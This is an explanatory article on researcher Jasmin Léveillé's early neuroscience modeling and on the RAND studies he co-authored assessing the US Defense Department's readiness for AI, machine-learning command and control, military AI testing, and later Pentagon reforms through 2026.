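# Jasmin Léveillé and RAND's Assessments of AI in US Defense

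## Jasmin Léveillé and the RAND studies he co-authored

Jasmin Léveillé is a researcher who co-authored two RAND Corporation studies of artificial intelligence (AI) in the US military. RAND is a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, that does much of its work for the US government. The first study, from 2019, assessed how well placed the US Department of Defense (DoD) was to use AI on a large scale. The second, published in two volumes in 2021, covered machine learning in Air Force command and control (C2), which means planning, directing and coordinating forces. A footnote in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) shows that by January 2026 DoD was issuing its AI strategy under a new name, the Department of War.

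One study has 24 authors and the other has nine. RAND printed the authors' names without biographies, so most information about Léveillé's earlier career comes from scientific papers that carry the same name.

### Neuroscience at Boston University

In 2010 a Jasmin Léveillé was working in the Department of Cognitive and Neural Systems at Boston University. That April, Léveillé, Versace and Grossberg published *Running as fast as it can* in the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience*. The paper models how the visual cortex joins scattered fragments of an image into the outline of an object.

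Their main example was the Kanizsa square, an illusion made of four disks, each with a wedge cut out, arranged so that the wedges face inward like the corners of a square. People see a bright square with distinct edges, although the space between the disks is blank. One disk alone produces no such edge. A model of this effect needs cells that fire when input reaches them from both sides along a line, but not from only one side. Grossberg's group calls this the bipole property. Without it, every dot in an image could spread lines across the whole field of view.

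Grossberg and his co-authors had worked on the rule since the 1980s, but their models of the layered cortex represented each cell's output as a smoothly varying rate. Real neurons often communicate in brief pulses called spikes, which arrive from different cells after different delays. Two spikes that reach a cell together may come from opposite sides or from the same side, so their arriving together is not enough to determine whether the line should continue.

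Léveillé and colleagues dealt with this by balancing excitation and inhibition. In their network, cells excite both distant cells along the same line and nearby inhibitory cells. When input comes from one side, the inhibition holds the target cell below its firing threshold. When input comes from both sides, the excitation adds up, but the inhibitory cells also suppress one another, so the total inhibition does not rise in proportion. The target cell then fires and the gap closes.

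The paper also took a position in a dispute about how quickly the brain represents contours. Some neuroscientists had argued that a single forward sweep of signals through the brain is enough, citing cells in monkeys that respond selectively to faces within 80 to 100 milliseconds. Experiments on illusory contours often gave longer times, in one case between 255 and 450 milliseconds for the widest gaps. The model accommodates both results. Clear input passes straight through the layers, while ambiguous input sets off a competition between possible groupings that feedback takes time to resolve. The simulations matched several kinds of recorded data, including responses to illusory contours and the synchronized rhythms known as gamma oscillations.

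Léveillé's other work from these years was closer to engineering. He was third of six authors on a 2008 paper about KInNeSS, a software framework for computational neuroscience. *MoNETA* (Gorchetchnikov, Leveille et al., 2011), on which he was second of twelve authors, describes a project with Hewlett-Packard Laboratories to build a biologically inspired software agent that could recognize objects, navigate and plan. The team tested the agent in a simulated Morris water maze, a standard experiment in which a rat swims until it finds a hidden platform.

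The neuroscientist and the RAND author are probably the same person, since the name is uncommon and this background would suit someone who went on to assess machine learning for the Air Force. This is an inference, because neither the papers nor the RAND title pages cover the years between 2011 and 2019. The papers list a university department but no degree or position, and his doctorate and job title at RAND are also unconfirmed.

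### The reports and the question of attribution

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) was the first study for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which DoD had set up in 2018 as the focal point of its AI strategy. Léveillé is eighth of the 24 authors. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a short brief published in January 2021, condenses the report and again lists Léveillé eighth.

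The second study had a different sponsor, the Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which requested it in 2019. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe, et al., 2021), published on July 15, 2021, presents the findings and recommendations. A second volume contains the technical analysis, including a case study on automatic target recognition. Léveillé is sixth of nine authors on both volumes. Walsh and colleagues had presented the work to the Air Force in March 2020 and issued their draft that April, so the study largely describes the technology as it was in early 2020.

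His place in these lists is little indication of how much he contributed. The 2019 report lists three names first, then eight in alphabetical order from Alkire to Wyne, then thirteen in alphabetical order from Elinoff to Warren. Léveillé is eighth because his surname begins with L. The C2 study similarly lists two names first, then six in alphabetical order, including Léveillé, and one last. The first alphabetical group in the 2019 report may have done more of the work than the second, but that is a guess from the order alone.

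The teams did not sign individual chapters, so Léveillé or any of his eight co-authors could have written the target-recognition case study, which combines object identification with an agent that learns where to look. Co-authorship shows that he took part in the research and agreed to be named on the result, but not that he would have worded each judgment the same way or contributed to every recommendation. Neither study contains a separate statement of his own views on military AI, so the findings should be attributed to the teams. Edward Geist is the only other person who co-authored both studies.

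### Machine learning and deep learning

Much of both studies is about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program gets its behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In their brief, Tarraf and colleagues described it as the design of algorithms that identify patterns in large data sets.

Computer chess illustrates the difference, and Walsh and colleagues used its history to explain where progress in AI comes from. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed a program that would search ahead through possible moves and score the resulting positions with a hand-made formula. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked in basically the same way, with better formulas and far more computing power. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2018, also searched ahead, but it had learned to judge positions by playing immense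 numbers of simulated games. It beat the strongest earlier chess program.

The most widely used form of machine learning at the time was supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers in advance. Suppose that analysts want software to find trucks in pictures taken by drones. They gather a large set of pictures and label each one "truck" or "no truck." The model is a mathematical function f with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Training is a search for values of θ that make the average error over the n labeled pictures small:

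average error = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, and L measures how far the model's output is from the label. The usual method is gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

After training, the parameters usually stay fixed and people run the model on new pictures. A military user needs the model to work on these new pictures, which a low error in training does not guarantee. If most of the truck pictures came from deserts, the model may rely on sand as much as on trucks, and then fail over a forest. Developers guard against this by holding back some labeled pictures and testing the model on them. The test is useful only to the extent that those pictures resemble what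 the drone will photograph later, and an enemy has good reason to camouflage trucks so that they look different.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. These networks only loosely resemble the brain. Léveillé's 2010 cortex model took its pattern of connections from anatomical studies, whereas a deep network acquires the strength of its connections through training. Such networks typically have millions of parameters, as Walsh and colleagues noted, and so need large amounts of data. They became practical once researchers could train them on graphics processors and had found ways to keep the correction signals from becoming too small or too large as they passed back through the layers.

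Tarraf and colleagues found that deep learning had brought notable progress in work with images, text and speech. They were more reserved about deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. It had done well in strategy and computer games, but in 2019 its real-world consequences were still unclear to them. They added that both kinds of progress depended on large labeled data sets and a great deal of computing power.

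### How RAND came to assess DoD

RAND's connection with AI dates back to 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. The organizers presented a program that imitated human thinking skills, and Tarraf and colleagues mention in a note that it may have been developed at RAND. The Pentagon's research agency, now DARPA, began funding work on AI for defense soon afterward.

RAND does its defense research through federally funded research and development centers. Each is a private organization, or a unit inside one, that a government agency supports over the long term for analysis it cannot easily get from its own staff or ordinary contractors. Two of these centers produced the studies Léveillé worked on. The National Defense Research Institute did the 2019 assessment. Its sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the defense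 intelligence agencies. Project AIR FORCE, which serves the Air Force and the Space Force, did the C2 study.

The sponsor pays for the research and usually frames the question, but the researchers are supposed to answer it independently. RAND says its safeguards are peer review, disclosure of who funded the work, a conflict-of-interest policy and a commitment to open publication. For the C2 study, Air Force experts reviewed the draft alongside the formal peer reviewers. The 2019 study was more delicate because the JAIC was both RAND's client and part of what RAND was assessing. Tarraf and colleagues were blunt about DoD's weaknesses, but one of their main criticisms was that DoD had given the JAIC too little authority and too few resources, which the JAIC had no reason to dispute. That criticism may well be right, but it is more convincing where it rests on evidence from outside the JAIC.

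In Section 238(e) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy, Congress assigned a study on AI topics to the senior DoD official responsible for coordinating the department's work on developing AI and bringing it into operational use. Tarraf and colleagues found that the section implicitly assumed DoD needed to be competitively positioned for AI. It was unclear whether DoD was ready to achieve this. The department had announced large ambitions, but building a system that works across the department requires much more than a successful demonstration.

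In December 2018 the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General John N. T. "Jack" Shanahan, asked RAND for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" Section 238(e). The wording left some room for interpretation, and the RAND team consulted the congressional staff who had drafted the section. From these talks the team arrived at three tasks: describing the state of AI as it relates to DoD and correcting misconceptions about it, assessing DoD's own position, and recommending steps for DoD and possibly for Congress.

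Tarraf and colleagues noted that the 2019 act contained as many as five definitions of AI, and the dozens of people they interviewed did not agree on one either. The team decided to work without a definition and asked how well DoD was placed to build or buy, test, field and sustain, at scale, "a set of technologies broadly falling under the AI umbrella." By "at scale" they meant use throughout the department, beyond prototypes, pilots and isolated cases. They did not address which technologies DoD ought to pursue or how it compared with other countries, because they considered both questions outside their mandate.

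## How the 2019 report judged the Pentagon's readiness for AI

The RAND team split its question about DoD's posture into six parts, which it called dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Organization | Vision, strategy, committed resources, and the roles and authority of each office |
| Advancement | Research, prototypes, and testing and verification |
| Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining the technology, and revising military procedures to make use of it |
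| Innovation | The internal culture for new ideas, and ways of bringing in outside inventions and inventors |
| Data | The data themselves, the rules for collecting and using them, and the storage and computing they need |
| Talent | The people DoD needs, and how it recruits, keeps and develops them |

Congressional staff had asked for an approach that could also serve for later technologies. Only the data dimension is specific to AI.

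The team soon found that advancement and adoption overlap. DoD usually develops a technology, buys it and then maintains it, but AI developers work in a loop. They train a model, put it into use, collect feedback and train it again, sometimes every few hours. Tarraf and colleagues therefore reported on advancement and adoption together.

### Interviews, case studies and a spending review

Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews, 68 with federal officials and 34 with people in industry and universities. Of the federal officials, 59 worked inside DoD, including acquisition executives, personnel managers, data officers and laboratory researchers. Outside government, the team interviewed people at seven universities, technology firms such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, defense contractors and two consulting firms. It also chose three investment banks, because they use AI for a wide range of tasks,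 and two hospitals, because they, like DoD, have often relied on a patchwork of computer systems from different contractors.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The team made no recordings and promised not to attribute any remark to a person or organization, so that people would speak freely. As a result, readers usually cannot tell who held an opinion, or how many others shared it.

The researchers then sorted several hundred pages of notes under headings that matched the six dimensions. One person did the detailed sorting for each dimension, which kept the labels consistent, but nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way. The team used no scoring scale. It treated recurring themes as important, then used its own expertise to decide whether a common opinion was correct. For example, many interviewees confused verifying an AI system with verifying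 ordinary software, and the team overruled them.

Six historical case studies supplemented the interviews. They covered DoD's past work on AI, its software development, its preparation for cyber operations, the "offset strategy" of seeking a military edge through technology, the spread of unmanned aircraft, and Big Safari, an Air Force organization known for rapid acquisition. RAND colleagues suggested candidates, and the team picked six that together addressed every dimension. The cases were too different to compare, so the team drew lessons from each separately. The history of unmanned aircraft, for instance, supported the point that clear, measurable goals help a new technology spread.

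The fourth source was a review of DoD's AI investments, based on raw budget data for 2019 and 2020. It was the only quantitative part of the study, and its methods and findings are in an annex that is not public.

Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that they had traded depth for breadth. They did not interview the intelligence community, the national laboratories or other federally funded research centers, and they warned that their sample might be biased because access had partly determined whom they met, especially in industry. The sponsor instructed them to leave out ethics because an advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, was already drafting ethical principles.

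The team also assumed, as the law did, that DoD should scale AI. So although the study could show that DoD was badly placed to spread AI across the department, it could not show that DoD would have done better to adopt only a few well-chosen systems.

### A coordinator without authority

RAND published the report on December 17, 2019, according to C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site. Overall, the report judged DoD's posture to be "significantly challenged across all dimensions." Its most detailed criticism concerned organization, particularly the JAIC.

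DoD had tasked the JAIC with spreading AI throughout the department. Under the memorandum that created the center, DoD's components had to coordinate with it on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. But the JAIC had no power to direct investments or halt a program that conflicted with DoD's strategy. It could keep a list of projects, though Tarraf and colleagues doubted that a list would help much.

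Even a list of DoD's AI initiatives was hard to compile, because the department had no settled rule for what counted as one or for who decided. Its budgets did not list AI separately when it was a small part of a larger system, such as an aircraft. An office could in principle stay below the threshold by describing its work as something else.

The center's position was also weak. When the study began, the center had a new director and a small staff, mostly officers on loan from the military services for six months at a time. Its budget was growing, from an initial $93 million to the $268 million DoD requested for fiscal year 2020, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*. The RAND team said it had no basis for judging the amount, but it was concerned that there was no multiyear commitment. Its industry interviewees considered such a commitment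 essential for changing a large organization.

Interviewees inside and outside DoD were unsure what the JAIC was for. Some wanted it to be a library of good practice, while others wanted a powerful agency reporting directly to the secretary of defense. DoD itself had not decided what it wanted the center to be, so Tarraf and colleagues did not think better publicity would solve this.

The other major organizational failing was the lack of baselines and metrics. A metric is the quantity being tracked, and a baseline is its value at the start. If DoD wants AI to shorten aircraft repairs, for example, it can show that the software helped only if it recorded how long repairs took before. DoD's 2018 AI strategy set out a vision and a list of activities but no measures of success. The team thought this would make it hard to manage expectations or keep the support of senior leaders and Congress.

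The published Army and Air Force strategies contained no metrics. The Army's stressed AI for combat, while the Air Force's was mainly about data and infrastructure. A brigadier general led the Army's AI task force, while a captain helped lead the Air Force's AI team. The RAND team found that both offices had limited or unclear authority.

### Data, innovation and talent

Tarraf and colleagues gave the example of an Army database that records the number of tanks at a facility. The figure looks simple but may be useless, because it could mean tanks that work, tanks assigned to a particular unit, or all the tanks on the site in any condition. Unless the database states which, an analyst cannot safely combine the figure with others from elsewhere. If one base counts only working tanks and another counts every tank, a machine-learning model trained to predict the demand for spare parts will treat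 the two figures as equivalent and learn a false pattern.

DoD's data had other problems besides missing explanations. Its software dated from a time when storage was scarce, so many systems kept only the data they immediately needed, often as totals without the original detail. Systems could give different values for the same fact, and senior leaders had learned to distrust them. Some officials held on to data because it gave them influence or because they feared a security breach if they shared it. Interviewees reported that getting access to the data for a single question could take most of a year, and understanding it could take up to six months more. When contractors had processed the data, it could be unclear who owned the result.

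These findings are strong because they draw partly on the experience of two of DoD's own early AI projects. Project Maven used machine learning to help analysts search drone video, and a JAIC project tried to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Both found that data quality and availability were a main barrier to progress.

Poor access to data also held back innovation, and outside companies struggled to get DoD data. Lengthy, costly contracting deterred startups. DoD laboratory researchers said that short projects and inflexible funding left little room for new ideas. Research organizations had few formal ways to exchange results and relied on personal contacts. Developers rarely dealt with the troops or analysts who would use their systems. The team acknowledged that most of these problems were older than the recent interest in AI.

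DoD could not track its AI talent because it had no job category for AI. Civilians with AI skills worked as operations researchers, program analysts, scientists, software developers or engineers, and some belonged to the cyber workforce. A search of personnel records by occupation would miss many of them and pick up many people without AI skills. The Army and Navy were considering a dedicated specialty for uniformed staff, but the Air Force and Marines were not. Some interviewees treated AI, software, cyber and data science as nearly interchangeable. Without a count of its specialists, DoD could not easily work out how many more it needed, and it was trying to hire in a market where private firms paid more and moved faster. Most DoD interviewees still thought the mission and the interest of the work would attract people.

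### The 11 recommendations

Tarraf and colleagues made four strategic recommendations, which called for major changes, and seven tactical ones. The first strategic recommendation, S-1, was to give DoD's AI offices the authority and resources their mission required. The team offered two ways to do this.

One option was to give the JAIC budget and workforce authority over the military services. This would probably have needed help from Congress, which had recently moved in the opposite direction by returning control of many purchases to the services. The other option, which fitted within existing arrangements, was for the JAIC director to chair a council with one AI leader from each service, and for each service to create or strengthen its own central AI office. Under either option, the director would present at least once a year to the senior forum that advises the deputy secretary of defense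 on resources.

The council would have been easier to set up, but it would have left the JAIC dependent on the deputy secretary's willingness to overrule a service. The team also mentioned a more modest role, in which the JAIC would set standards and share good practice, but expected this to bring slower progress.

Four tactical recommendations concerned planning. The JAIC should write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics, and so should each service's AI office. The JAIC should also lead a review of all of DoD's AI investments once or twice a year, and hold a technical workshop about as often where project teams could learn from one another. For the first road map, the team advised focusing on enterprise AI, meaning software for office functions such as finance and personnel, while building the foundations for military uses.

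Two recommendations covered testing and verification. Another was that all DoD agencies bring researchers, developers and operators together, for example through user groups for office software and through experimental units that would try out prototypes for combat.

The team urged DoD to treat data as a critical resource, collect them systematically and share them more widely while protecting them. It also suggested releasing selected data sets to outside researchers. Its last strategic recommendation was "permeability," which meant letting specialists move more easily between uniformed, reserve and civilian posts, and between DoD and outside jobs. Industry interviewees had said that AI specialists expect to change roles or employers every two to four years, which does not fit a traditional military career.

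### The JAIC as client

When the report came out, Breaking Defense, a defense news site, cautioned that the JAIC's director had commissioned a study whose central recommendation was a stronger JAIC. The site respected RAND's independence but noted that RAND was not known for challenging the basic premises of DoD's questions.

The finding that the JAIC lacked authority holds up well against this objection, because both the memorandum that created the center and interviews with DoD officials outside it support the finding. The report also criticized the JAIC, its client, for having no road map and a mission too vague to plan around, and it reported uneven support across DoD for the center's first projects. Congressional staff had insisted on an independent assessment. Three RAND reviewers and one outsider, Frank Kendall, examined the draft.

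The case for the remedy, a strong central office, is weaker. It came largely from companies, and Tarraf and colleagues conceded that DoD may resemble a conglomerate more than a single firm because its services have historically been independent. The consulting firms interviewed also had a commercial interest in advising on such reorganizations. Kendall knew the subject very well, but he was not an obvious skeptic of central control, since he had been the Pentagon's acquisition chief, a post that Congress later abolished when it returned power to the services.

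### What DoD and Congress did next

DoD accepted the criticism, at least in public. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, who called the report "a thorough and thoughtful critique." A JAIC spokesperson said that DoD "has not been standing still" and had already reached some of the same conclusions. In October 2019 the deputy secretary had made the JAIC's director the senior official for coordinating AI development, but Breaking Defense noted that the director could still only offer guidance to the military services.

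Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. It moved the JAIC from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary and gave its director some authority to award contracts. These changes strengthened the JAIC but did not give it control over the services' budgets.

In December 2021 the deputy secretary established the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC and took over the work of several other organizations. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the CDAO's head as the principal adviser to the secretary on data, analytics and AI. Combining data and AI in one office fit RAND's finding that bad data had been holding back the AI projects.

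The new office initially reported to the deputy secretary. In 2025 DoD placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, one level lower. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned the move could bury AI work inside the department. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, replied that having DoD's innovation offices under one leader helped it move faster. Either view could be right, but the change ended the direct reporting line to DoD's top leadership that RAND had thought important.

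DoD issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, one of three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reviews for contractors. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and relies on seven "pace-setting projects," each with a single accountable leader and measurable outcomes. AFCEA, a defense electronics association, lists Swarm Forge, Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents among them. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* describes work on swarms, battle-management agents and generative AI for DoD personnel. The strategy pursues combat, intelligence and office uses at once, whereas RAND had advised the JAIC to begin with office functions.

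The office changed its name again on November 13, 2026, to the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, traced the change to an executive order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The new name does not indicate a technical milestone. The office's redesigned website named only two leaders, and DoD spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and control. People had been unsure what the JAIC did in 2019, and by 2026 it was also hard to find out who was in charge.

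### Which recommendations DoD carried out

DoD only partly carried out the governance recommendation. It kept a central AI office and for some years gave it direct access to the deputy secretary, but the office never got the budget authority over the services that RAND's stronger option would have given it.

Planning and measurement were slow to improve. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations that closely match RAND's complaints. GAO asked DoD to issue guidance on what a complete AI strategy must include, plan an inventory of its AI activities, and define who was responsible for collaboration. DoD agreed with all seven, acknowledging more than two years after the RAND report that much of this work remained.

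The 2026 strategy responds more directly to the demand for metrics. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define metrics for the seven projects and told it to report at least monthly after that. However, these metrics track "deployment velocity," which doesn't show whether the software improves anything. RAND had wanted measures of adoption and impact, with a baseline for comparison.

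Progress on data is also incomplete. The January memoranda contain firm orders to open access to data, which suggests that the sharing RAND recommended had not become routine. The Army opened a data operations center in April 2026 as a six-month pilot. In November it extended the pilot by a year while leaders decided on the center's future (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). It is unclear whether DoD adopted some of the smaller proposals, such as the regular technical workshop and the release of selected data sets.

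The talent problem has changed least. In December 2023, GAO found that DoD still could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills, a finding covered in Defense One's *Who is an AI worker?* (2023). In August 2024, DoD sent a corrective plan that proposed designating digital and AI officers throughout the department to help identify these workers. GAO lists its recommendation as open.

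## What the 2019 report found on testing and verifying military AI

DoD uses AI for tasks as different as payroll and missile defense, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. Tarraf and colleagues therefore placed applications on a spectrum by four factors.

| Factor | Enterprise AI | Operational AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the environment | Tight control, few threats | Uncertain, hostile, partly outside DoD's control |
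| Resources (data, computing, communications) | Ample, or obtainable | Scarce |
| Tempo | Hours or days | Up to real time |
| Cost of failure | Low, and recovery is possible | High |

Enterprise AI includes finance and personnel software, as well as systems for managing health records. The examples of operational AI were the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems and Skyborg, an Air Force prototype. Mission-support AI lies between the two. In Project Maven, for instance, drones collect video over a war zone, but the video is processed in the United States. The team described the three categories as a simplification with fuzzy boundaries. The factors are independent in principle but tend to change together in practice.

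Two tasks that look alike to a user can be far apart on this spectrum. Software in the Pentagon that finds cats in web pictures has a large labeled data set and plenty of time. Finding missile launchers in satellite images during a battle is also object recognition, but it may need a different technical approach. In 2019, the team considered the first task feasible and thought the second might not be.

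### Why the four factors make testing harder

Testers can try office software on the same kind of records that it will later process, but in combat the enemy can change the conditions after the test. Computing resources may also be scarcer, so a model that does well on a large server may do worse on a small computer in an aircraft that has lost its data link. A clerk can hold a suspicious payment until the next day, but a missile-defense crew may have only seconds to correct a mistake, so the test has to establish how the system performs with little human help.

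The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more evidence DoD needs. A standard calculation, which is not RAND's, shows roughly how much. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that fails once in 100 uses, this chance drops to 5 percent after about 300 tests, so testers need about 300 consecutive passes to be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than one in 100. To have the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000.

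Even then, the result holds only for the model tested and for conditions like those in the tests. Developers need new evidence each time they retrain the model.

### "Nowhere close"

Tarraf and colleagues distinguished two kinds of checks. Verification and validation let designers trust their own design. Testing and evaluation let managers judge whether the system meets its requirements, and help users and operators decide whether to trust it. They concluded that the state of both for AI was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications," particularly where a failure could endanger people.

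The team's judgment was not based on measurements, but researchers in DoD, universities and industry all told the team that they lacked solutions. DoD's researchers could not predict which technical approach would eventually work.

Engineers who verify safety-critical control systems usually rely on mathematical proof or simulation. A proof can cover every case within a model of the system, including cases no tester would think to try, but Tarraf and colleagues found that such proofs typically did not scale to large systems. Simulation can handle larger systems, but it was hard to find a theoretical basis for confidence in the results. For example, a million simulated flights may all omit the same rare event. Both methods also depend on a simplified description of the world, so if that description leaves out dust on a camera lens, neither will reveal how dust affects the system.

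Machine learning adds the problem of checking the training data, since wrong labels or a biased selection of images can cause a model to make errors even if the training procedure works perfectly. The team thought developers had to verify the data as well as the model, but conceded that it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve.

Many interviewees had confused testing AI with ordinary software testing, which was only a small part of what AI needed and was still an unsolved problem for large programs. The code that runs a neural network may do exactly what its programmers intended even when the network mistakes a school bus for a launcher. Programmers can check a sorting program against a precise statement of what it should do, but nobody has an equally precise definition of what a launcher looks like from above in every kind of weather.

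### Monitoring as a substitute

Several people in industry suggested, as a practical alternative, watching the system while it runs and stepping in when it goes wrong. Tarraf and colleagues replied that this assumes that operators can detect the problem early enough, that the consequences are manageable, and that operators can take the system offline.

All three are reasonable for a model that sorts a bank's email. Staff notice misdirected messages, the harm is small, and people can sort the mail by hand for a day. In war, early detection may fail because many errors leave no trace. If software overlooks a launcher in a satellite image, nobody receives an alert. The consequences may be unmanageable if the first visible error is a strike on a friendly aircraft. Switching off a ship's defenses during a missile attack may be worse than leaving a faulty system on. If an enemy knew that operators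 would shut down a system for behaving oddly, it could try to provoke that behavior.

Monitoring is still useful for military AI because it can catch some failures that testers missed, but RAND objects to using it in place of checks before deployment.

### Brittleness and commercial metrics

Tarraf and colleagues called deep-learning algorithms brittle, meaning that they can perform well in familiar conditions but fail after a change that would hardly affect a person's performance. Their main evidence was the variety of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. In a well-known case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that caused a vision system to classify it as a rifle.

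Commercial algorithms also relied on assumptions that do not suit combat. Developers expected to retrain them through a connection to the cloud, which a unit in the field may not have. Large sets of battlefield data were often unavailable, and it was unclear whether artificial data could replace them. The team also described deep learning as "somewhat artisanal," because developers often built a model by hand for one application and could not readily use it for another. This last point is now the most outdated, because general-purpose language models can draft a memo, write software and summarize a report without separate training for each task.

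Another mismatch concerned how developers measure success. A detector's precision is the share of the objects it flags that are what it is looking for, and its recall is the share of all such objects that it finds. Lisa Porter, a senior DoD research official, told Congress in December 2018 that commercial search applications favor precision over recall. Someone searching the web wants good results at the top and rarely minds if the search engine leaves out other good pages.

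Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of satellite images contains 10 missile launchers. One detector flags 5 objects, and all 5 are launchers:

precision = 5/5 = 100%, recall = 5/10 = 50%

Another flags 40 objects, of which 9 are launchers:

precision = 9/40 = 22.5%, recall = 9/10 = 90%

The cautious detector raises no false alarms but misses half the launchers, while the other misses only one launcher but raises 31 false alarms. The second detector is probably the better choice if analysts review every flagged object. Tarraf and colleagues made the same argument about software that supports analysts.

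However, this preference depends on what happens after the model flags an object. If a weapon fired at every flagged object, 31 false alarms could be catastrophic. Analysts with too little time may also start to ignore a detector that is usually wrong. This mismatch is easier to fix than brittleness because developers can often trade precision for recall in the same model by changing its confidence threshold for flagging objects. Choosing the right balance still requires knowing the mission. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly cautioned that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

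### How practical are adversarial attacks?

In a later RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, who did not include Léveillé, examined whether an enemy could use adversarial examples in practice to hide objects from military AI. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to DoD than academic research implies.

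In a digital experiment, the team trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut this to 8 percent, and one with no inside knowledge cut it to 18 percent. The team then put printed patterns on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions of the patterns had reduced detection almost to zero, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out. The team estimated that an enemy might need patterns the size of football fields to hide from military aircraft at the distances from which they observe. Combining several kinds of sensors would make hiding harder still.

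These results weaken the argument that adversarial examples make military AI easy to defeat, but much of the claim that it is brittle still stands. One of the models often mistook the Jeep for a building, and the team noted that two of its three models were not designed for desert conditions. In a separate test on voice recordings, simple changes reduced accuracy more than a sophisticated attack did, so an enemy may not need a sophisticated attack. Software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time on clean recordings, 70 percent after the sophisticated attack, 56 percent with added static and 32 percent with a reduced sampling rate.

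The study covered only a few models and did not examine decoys, which are meant to swamp analysts with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on audio systems might be approaching practical use.

### Recommendations S-2 and T-5

Recommendation S-2 called on DoD to work with industry and universities to advance the science and practice of testing and verification. The JAIC was to coordinate the work and keep Congress informed. DARPA and the military laboratories would develop the theory, the JAIC would issue guidelines within DoD, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help set national standards. Ideally the theory would come first, but DoD was already deploying AI, so Tarraf and colleagues wanted it to adopt the best available practices in the meantime.

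Recommendation T-5 was that every AI effort DoD funds should have a budget for testing and verification, including any essential test facilities. This was meant to make developers consider testing from the start. The team proposed no minimum share of project funds, so a program could nominally comply by budgeting a token amount.

### DoD's testing rules since 2024

The Department of Defense (DoD) now has much more detailed guidance than in 2019. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It states that DoD plans, funds, runs and reports on such tests for AI-enabled systems. The manual comes close to T-5 for the systems it covers, but T-5 applied to all funded AI efforts, including early research.

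The manual also requires testers to keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data. Developers must never see this set, so that they can't tune a model to it. The set must represent real operations and include unfamiliar conditions. Testers must also examine the model together with the rest of the system and its human operators, and continue doing so after deployment.

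Developmental testing takes place earlier, while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable, they are sensitive to small changes in input, and the models are too opaque for testers to generalize from a few results. It recommends involving testers early and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof. Another Department of Defense guidebook, dated September 2025, covers autonomous systems.

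This guidance offers little on the most advanced models. The manual as issued excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, until test procedures for them mature. The February 2025 guidebook leaves testing generative AI to later editions. An undated Department of Defense web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging."

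Generative AI is difficult to test partly because a request to summarize an intelligence report has many acceptable answers and many subtly wrong ones, whereas a picture either contains a launcher or does not. Precision and recall do not apply directly, so testers need another way to grade each answer. DoD nevertheless made generative AI for its personnel a priority in its January 2026 strategy, about a year after the manual omitted it.

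### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons. The office's director had approved the AI testing manual less than six months earlier. Hegseth wrote in a memo that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

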